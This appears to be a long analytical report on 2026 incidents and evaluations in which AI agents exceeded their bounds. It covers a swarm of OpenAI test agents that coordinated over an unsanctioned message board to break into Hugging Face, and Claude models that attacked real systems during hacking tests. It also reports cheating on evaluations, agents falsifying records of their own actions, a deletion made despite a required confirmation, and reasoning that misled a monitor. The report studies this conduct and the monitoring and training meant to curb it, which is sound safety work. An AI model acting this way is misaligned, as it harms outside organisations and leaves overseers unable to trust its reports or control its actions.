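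Even a weak agent can act outside its assigned bounds. The Replit deletion happened a year before Opus 5 came out, when agents were far less skilled.

Crossing a technical boundary takes more skill, because the agent has to understand how the barrier works and find a gap in it. But in the cases in the table, much of that extra skill was ordinary engineering. Opus 5 tested the filter the way programmers routinely track down a bug, by cutting down an input until they know which part causes the failure. The search for logins required deeper knowledge of operating systems, which also helps in finding out why a program hangs. These cases support the weak form of the inseparability claim for boundaries that have gaps.

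The failed web search is the most useful case for separating motivation from opportunity. Opus 5 tried to overstep its bounds, and the attempt failed because the sandbox lacked the flaw. A company that counted only successful oversteps would have missed this attempt and would not know how often the model tries.

### Cheating rates and what they say about motivation

AISI's tests of hacking ability allow a rough check of whether skill determines how often agents break rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it gives the model a shortcut to its goal and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs. OpenAI's models became considerably better at hacking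 across these three releases, but their cheating rate hardly changed.

Skill could still have affected these rates. A model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat, so a weaker model may cheat more often than a stronger one even if both are equally likely to cheat when stuck. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models can solve, or only tasks that neither can. Some of the rates may also be lower because the models recognized that they were being evaluated.

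The kind of cheating also varied by developer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems outside the task or looked for answers online, while Claude models got around sandbox restrictions. AISI concludes that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating, and that capability alone doesn't explain it.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in automated audits of its own models on simulated work. Mythos 5 was slightly more reckless with its tools than the less capable Opus 4.8. Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Mythos 5 and is also more capable than Opus 4.8, was significantly less reckless. Greater skill therefore did not consistently come with more recklessness. But Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 did. A single score for good conduct would have hidden this problem, which matters a great deal when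 an agent's bounds are set by instructions.

These results somewhat support the prediction, drawn from Drexler's and Ngo's arguments, that equally skilled agents can behave very differently depending on their training. They count against the idea that every gain in effectiveness makes an agent more likely to go around a boundary. They don't refute Yudkowsky's view of what happens by default, since developers have been training against this behaviour.

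A high cheating rate doesn't always mean bad motivation, because a model may misunderstand the rules. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called the attempts wrong less than half the time and often said they were allowed, possibly because of such misunderstandings. But misunderstanding can't explain every case. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activations during some reckless actions and found signs that the model represented the actions as transgressions at the time.

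### Cheating inside the workspace

An agent can cheat without leaving its bounds. If the build-repair agent deletes the test that keeps failing, the build passes and the team is cheated, but the agent has changed only the project it was allowed to change. NIST, the American standards agency, describes another kind of cheating, in which an agent solves a test using information that the testers didn't mean it to have and that it wouldn't have in real work. Mythos 5 sometimes did this in training by recovering the official solution from a project's history.

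An agent can also leave its bounds without cheating. If the build-repair agent uses a colleague's login to download the correct version of a missing library, the repair is genuine, but nobody gave the agent that access. ROME's mining didn't help it with its tasks, so it wouldn't count as cheating under AISI's definition.

An overall cheating rate combines these, so a model could improve its score by no longer deleting tests while still borrowing logins. For an agent trusted with bounded work, a more relevant measure is how often it goes ahead when a boundary blocks its task. Anthropic added a similar measure to its audit of Opus 5, which tracks how often a model acts without a required human approval. Allowing for chance, Opus 5 did as well as or better than the other models compared. But in one of the audit's scenarios, Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed fresh confirmation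 from the user. It quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs.

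## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox and given it problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark that asks models to exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. Unlike ROME and the Claude agents working inside Anthropic, which overstepped during ordinary engineering, OpenAI's agents had been told to hack, but only the program named in their task.

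### From a missing file to a break-in

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did and why. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day in August, along with a longer technical report.

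The first signs came in May, during training. An agent needed a database file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents on an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

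The next day, an agent with an impossible task asked for help on the rebuilt service, and its request started a new message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board, and by 13 July agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet. A day later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from initial access to one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and copied four private code repositories.

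Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing whose model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents after an alert about suspicious activity in its own research systems, which agents had also broken into.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they note.

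The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had lied to them. The findings on motives are therefore less certain than the number of messages.

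The record of who took part is more reliable. To check it, Wijk and colleagues had an agent search for the senders of 100 randomly chosen messages, and it matched 99 of the messages to agents in the transcripts.

### Ordinary access, new exploits and many agents

The message board required no more access than the agents already had for installing packages. An agent repairing a build also needs a service for installing packages, so it might find a gap that allows a similar overstep during its normal work.

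Breaking into Hugging Face took more specialised skill. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and at Hugging Face, and wrote working exploits for them. This is strong evidence that they could do work that was off limits to them, but it doesn't show that the skill came from coding. OpenAI describes the main model's training only in outline.

Having many agents also made up for limits in individual skill. Suppose that each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 700 agents finds it is then about 97%. If that agent posts its discovery, the other 699 can use it too. Copies of one model probably overlook many of the same things, so the real advantage would be smaller.

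The group also did things that no single agent could have done. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from how the test scores it. The board let information from finished agents reach agents that were still running. Some agents risked failing their own task to provide this information. Others passed on notes before they ran out of budget, so a project could outlast the agent that started it. One agent took over such a project and then sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active.

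Testing one agent in one sandbox would not reveal these abilities. METR assessed agents earlier that year and found that they had the means to start small rogue deployments but not to make them robust. The message board makes that limit less reassuring, because a group can keep working for days even if its members come and go.

But the group was badly organised. Agents duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and drew confident conclusions from very little data. The attack also provides little evidence of whether they could have withstood a determined effort to remove them. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because many agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

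### Why the agents joined

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs are impossible to exploit through the flaw the task names. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the company counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Agents that could make progress legitimately seem to have had little reason to look for help.

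The agents soon found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they set out to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

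Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scoring, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining access or logins that could be useful more widely, though an agent could have several reasons. The main reason was learning about the scoring for around 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30.

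Others have described the motive differently. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's own investigation pointed to stealing the solutions, and OpenAI also names the search for solutions as a main reason. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the agents' reasons overlapped heavily and both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test.

Some agents went further, giving up a chance of completing their own task to help the others, or gathering logins and access because the group might find them useful. Recklessness doesn't fully explain this, because helping the group was a goal beyond the assigned task. A goal can evidently spread from one agent to many and grow well beyond what any user requested. The group's projects were still mostly about passing the tests, and the investigators found only weak and very rare signs of reasoning about how to deceive people.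 But agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scoring system, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A second agent hesitated over harming a real company's systems, but when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the second agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

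No agent tried to alert a person. The search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and some of those decided that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

### How many agents declined

Few agents refused to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it, over 90% joined. At most about 53 did not, and some of those may just have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined entirely after judging the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but doesn't say how many there were. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, but some of them had stopped running before it began, so they can't all count as refusals.

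Some agents refused only particular actions. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using a stolen login. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be manipulating a real person. That agent was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face logins.

Lack of skill can't easily explain these refusals. Nearly all the agents ran on one of two models, with similar tools, and any agent that read the board could find working methods there, so those that refused could probably have taken part. Their refusals therefore support the idea behind the motivation view, that equally skilled agents can behave differently.

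A company has much less reason to trust a model if its copies refuse in some runs and attack in others, because the outcome may depend on chance or on which messages they happened to read. A single attacker may be enough, since it could share what it found. If each of 533 agents independently refused 99.9% of the time, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one attacked. The agents that refused did little to protect anyone else, because they didn't report the attack.

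### The highly persistent model and OpenAI's response

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" and to collaborate with other agents. Customers want both qualities in a coding agent, and both contributed to the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks. They were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

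Nobody can work out from these shares how much more dangerous the persistent model was without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. In the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents found on the board but only 5% of those in the attack, so its agents may have been roughly half as likely as the others to go from the board to the attack. They may also have run at different times or had smaller budgets, which could explain some of the difference.

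OpenAI's review of the training records suggests how this tendency developed. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, the company's agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to explore. This sometimes helped them complete the task, so training rewarded the tendency along with the skill.

In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the agent software and standing instructions that customers get. The model was the same, so most of the change was probably in what it tried to do, though different software can also change what it is able to reach. A hundredfold reduction would be a large improvement, but it would still leave seven attackers out of 700.

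After the incident, OpenAI restricted access to the internal model, paused some of its training and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. These measures reduce agents' opportunities to act outside their bounds and change their motivation to do so, but leave their skill largely intact.

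Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face transcripts can't show how much the agents influenced one another, because the agents that read the board also tended to have impossible tasks and large budgets. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this influence directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got an ordinary programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

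In most of the experiments, an agent could also see a shared record of its teammates' work. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. They come from several experiments with somewhat different designs, so small differences between the results mean little.

| What the agent saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
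| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| No other work, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

Every row used the same model weights and the same rule against cheating. An agent that rarely cheated when working alone nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. A company that tested only single agents would badly underestimate how often this model cheats in a team.

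A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, so some of the increase could come from a better method rather than a change in motivation. The sentence about acceptance is the best evidence that method isn't the full explanation, because it raised the rate to 44% without showing the agents a cheat. The note about the audit also suggests this, because cheating fell even though the agents could still see the cheat. The method probably still matters, because a third of agents copied cheats that a reviewer had nearly always rejected.

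Warnings from honest teammates helped much more when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In the networks without warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so whether cheating spreads may depend heavily on the task.

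Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which suggests a skilled model can resist this kind of influence, at least in this setting. But in another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The agents in these experiments cheated on a faulty test inside their workspace, which is much milder than attacking a company. The results therefore can't show how many of the 700 attackers would not have attacked if they had been alone. But they make it plausible that seeing others take part changed what the agents were willing to do, as the agent that cited its peers suggested.

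### Does a hacking test tell us about coding agents?

This case may have little bearing on a company that uses agents to repair builds. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had switched off filters that would normally block such work. The permitted and forbidden actions were therefore unusually similar, differing mainly in whose software the agents attacked. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents.

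This objection is convincing about frequency. The incident is poor evidence of how often a commercial coding agent would attack an outside company, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that the usual safeguards would make such attacks much rarer. An agent with two hours, a solvable problem and no other agents to talk to would also lack most of the conditions that led to this attack.

The objection is weaker for the early steps, because those came from tasks that weren't about hacking. Before the May agent left its note about a missing file, another agent had tried to get around its internet restrictions because it couldn't open links it needed for a spreadsheet task. In a different training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine to change the time, and training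 rewarded it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) later reproduced the step in which agents that can't finish a task ask for help through a channel nobody assigned them.

A build can also be impossible to repair for a mundane reason, such as a library that its maintainers have taken offline. The agent would then have an unsolvable task and access to a package service, much like the agents in May. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping would help here too, if the company running the agent also counts "this can't be done" as a successful result.

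## Claude models that attacked real systems, and how their successors behaved

Broken tasks also contributed to attacks by Claude models on real organisations. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a model taking a hacking test reached the internet and broke into systems unrelated to the test. Anthropic then reran the models with altered evidence and tested newer models in similar situations. One newer model was better at hacking than Claude Mythos 5, which had behaved worst, yet it overstepped far less often. This suggests that the models differed in motivation and not just in skill, unless the newer one was simply better at noticing a test.

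### Four hacking tests with an open internet connection

All the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic ran in an environment from Irregular, the security company behind CyScenarioBench. Each prompt described a fictional target and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. No prompt listed which systems were in scope. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

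Claude Mythos 5 made the most serious attack. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. PyPI took the package down within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's machine leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

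An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model concluded that the internet was a sealed replica and that neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants. It broke into one and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. It then got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

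The Claude models needed little skill to reach the internet because the configuration mistake gave them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't need an unknown software flaw to get online. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions, even though the models made no effort to hide them.

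It is hard to say how often models do this. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Most of those runs may never have gone online, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher than six in 141,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

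In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than misconduct, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it said it had trusted those statements too much. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing.

The best evidence of bias comes from comparing how Mythos 5 judged the same outputs during the attack and in isolation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies said "real" for 79% of the outputs. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly treated what it saw as real after only 1% of its actions. If the model had simply lacked the skill to recognise a real system, the copies would have made the same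 mistake. Something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from using that skill.

The research model was less biased. While deliberating, it judged 31% of its observations to be signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy shown them one at a time did so for 66%. It also admitted its bias when questioned, while Mythos 5 tended to hold to its position. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

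It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting its internal activations showed some signs of doubts it hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight in any of the incidents. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and a phone number to register the accounts it needed to upload the package. It sought these resources to complete a bounded task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

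Biased reasoning also weakens the monitoring that companies use to judge a model's motivation. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review its models' work afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably caught the behaviour.

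### Rerunning a model with the evidence changed

Anthropic used resampling to find out what would have stopped the models. It cut a transcript off just before a harmful step, edited what the model had seen, and let the model continue many times from that point. If the attack rate changes, the edit probably caused the change. The method doesn't depend on honest explanations from the model.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Runs that acted against the real target |
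|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Strong signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

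Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference. It had assumed it had permission. When it saw that it didn't, it mostly stopped, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. But it rarely checked for itself. In reruns of the original transcript, it questioned who owned the system or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time. A company could manage an agent like this fairly well by clearly marking the agent's boundaries, but it would have to anticipate every one.

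Mythos 5 is more worrying. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the system might be real in about 11% of runs without the added signs and 88% with them, but it went ahead just as often. Only the flat statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. What it did therefore depended much less on its stated beliefs than we would expect if those beliefs were the reason for the attack.

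Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic thinks a model's earlier actions make it more likely to continue in the same way. This suggests that a rule is easier to enforce before an agent has begun to break it. It doesn't show that an instruction at the start of a build repair loses its effect after three turns, because these runs were already well out of bounds when the reminder arrived.

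The research model's decision to stop turned out to be partly luck. In July, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic had described recognising a real target and stopping unprompted as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic reran the model from the moment it did so, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. How bad that is depends on whether each stretch of ten actions is a fresh chance to stop:

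P(stops within n stretches) = 1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

If the model's chance of stopping at each action doesn't depend on its earlier actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 actions 90% of the time. But a model that has convinced itself to continue may stay convinced, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic reran the research model from the point where its target disappeared, this time telling it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit before it attacked anyone. These models were skilled enough to attack, but apparently had little tendency to do so as long as they had an acceptable way to fail.

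Resampling has limits. The model still sees the rest of the transcript, including the earlier misconduct, which may lead it to carry on in the same way. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses from outside systems, and language models judged most of the results.

### The AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5

AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, during hacking tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

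This was the worst case, but there were others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's incident report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 such cases in 122 attempts by all the agents AISI tested. These rates are far higher than any Anthropic found in its own archive, probably in part because every agent in AISI's tests could reach the internet.

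In October, AISI published a study of why the model did it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The method resembles resampling. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and inserted up to 16 statements saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment.

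When given about four such statements, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When given all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts that implied one, but it did not always work.

Anthropic had found that one unambiguous statement always stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. AISI's results may differ because Anthropic put its statement in the newest output, while AISI's statements were in a summary that got further back in the model's context with every turn. AISI also used a stricter test, which counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

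The excuses that Mythos 5 gave are good evidence of a bias towards continuing. It argued that no responsible exercise would require attacking an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that the attack was required. It also took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was released in 2026. Every invalid argument that the researchers recorded favoured continuing, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. Weak reasoning would also have produced errors that favoured stopping, and the weaker models would have made more errors.

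Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. For some models, the gap between what they said and what they did shrank or vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a company can't establish how an agent will behave by asking whether it understands the rules.

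### More skilled models that overstepped less

Both organisations then tested several models in new simulated scenarios. Anthropic built hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and engineering tasks that an agent couldn't finish without getting past its sandbox. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a hacking exercise and could attack an outside party. The bottom row shows AISI's results, and the other rows show Anthropic's.

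| What the model did | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to get out of its sandbox during an engineering task | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party | 8% | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 is the most useful test of the motivation view. Mythos 5.1 wrote more exploits than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's security tests, and Anthropic calls it the most capable model in its comparison. Yet it acted outside its bounds less than half as often as Mythos 5 in the hacking exercises, and almost never in the other two tests. If being able to act outside its bounds were enough to make a model do so, Mythos 5.1 should have done it at least as often as Mythos 5.

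Later models look similar. Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's security tests, never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

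These drops happened because the models tried less often. A loss of skill can't explain them, and the simulated environments gave the models much the same opportunities. The models tried less partly because they judged the evidence better. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, every model that did serious harm had first written that the people it targeted, or everything around it, were fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often, but they were also less likely than Mythos 5 to do harm when they did reach it, so better judgement of the facts isn't the whole explanation.

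Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. But Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of the engineering tasks, which covered software, data and server work and are the most relevant to a team with a failing build. These tasks were impossible without crossing the boundary, so the rate in everyday repairs would be much lower. The most skilled model had the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far weaker hacker, had the highest, at 70%.

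OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, with newer models attempting attacks more often. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that rising skill partly explains this, because GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not going ahead were mostly practical obstacles. A model like that may start attacking once it is skilled enough to overcome them. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited obstacles, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

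So a low rate of overstepping can come from inability as well as restraint, and only restraint gives any reason to expect a more skilled successor to behave well. Opus 4.8's 8% is also doubtful because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, and it might have gone further with more room.

### What Anthropic changed in training

Mythos 5.1 differs from Mythos 5 in many ways, so comparing the two can't show why it behaved better. Two other Anthropic comparisons come closer to an experiment, because the versions compared in each started from the same model.

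While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made two versions. It trained one on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left those tasks out of the other version's training and penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

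Anthropic later took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the shared starting point averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. This is decent evidence that training can change how a model treats an obstacle. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also reported how the two later versions compared at coding and hacking, and how often each attacked.

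In the other experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks, then put it and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic made the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. The variant attacked in 38% of runs and the others in none. Training that rewarded cheating could therefore take Opus 4.8 from never attacking to attacking often, without it needing new hacking skill.

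Anthropic still can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Mild biased reasoning appeared in 2 to 4% of its training episodes but became less common as training went on, so the training doesn't seem to have directly rewarded it. Many training tasks use mock websites and applications, which may have taught models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were fake.

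### Could the newer models have recognised the tests?

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic credits changes in its training. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the improvement comes from better alignment or greater evaluation awareness. In their scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. In April, AISI had similarly said it couldn't rule out that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 behaved well because they knew about the test.

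Two kinds of suspicion can bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nothing it does can hurt anyone, and so attack more often in tests than it would in reality. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may instead behave better than usual, so the low rates for the newer Claude models may be too low.

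A rough calculation shows how much awareness could explain. Suppose that a model always behaves when it suspects an alignment test, which happens in a share s of runs, and oversteps at a rate r in the others:

measured rate = (1 − s) × r

AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If it did so equally often in the weakened sandbox, the measured 3.1% would be consistent with r = 78%, twice the rate for Mythos 5. In that case, the low score alone would not be evidence of improvement.

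That is an extreme assumption. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model that considers a possibility may not believe it or act on it. The drop from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios is harder to explain this way. If Mythos 5.1 would otherwise have attacked as often as Mythos 5, suspicion would have had to stop it from attacking in 99.5% of runs. Suspicion also doesn't always stop the model, since it did serious harm in a third of Anthropic's hacking exercises while writing that they were simulated.

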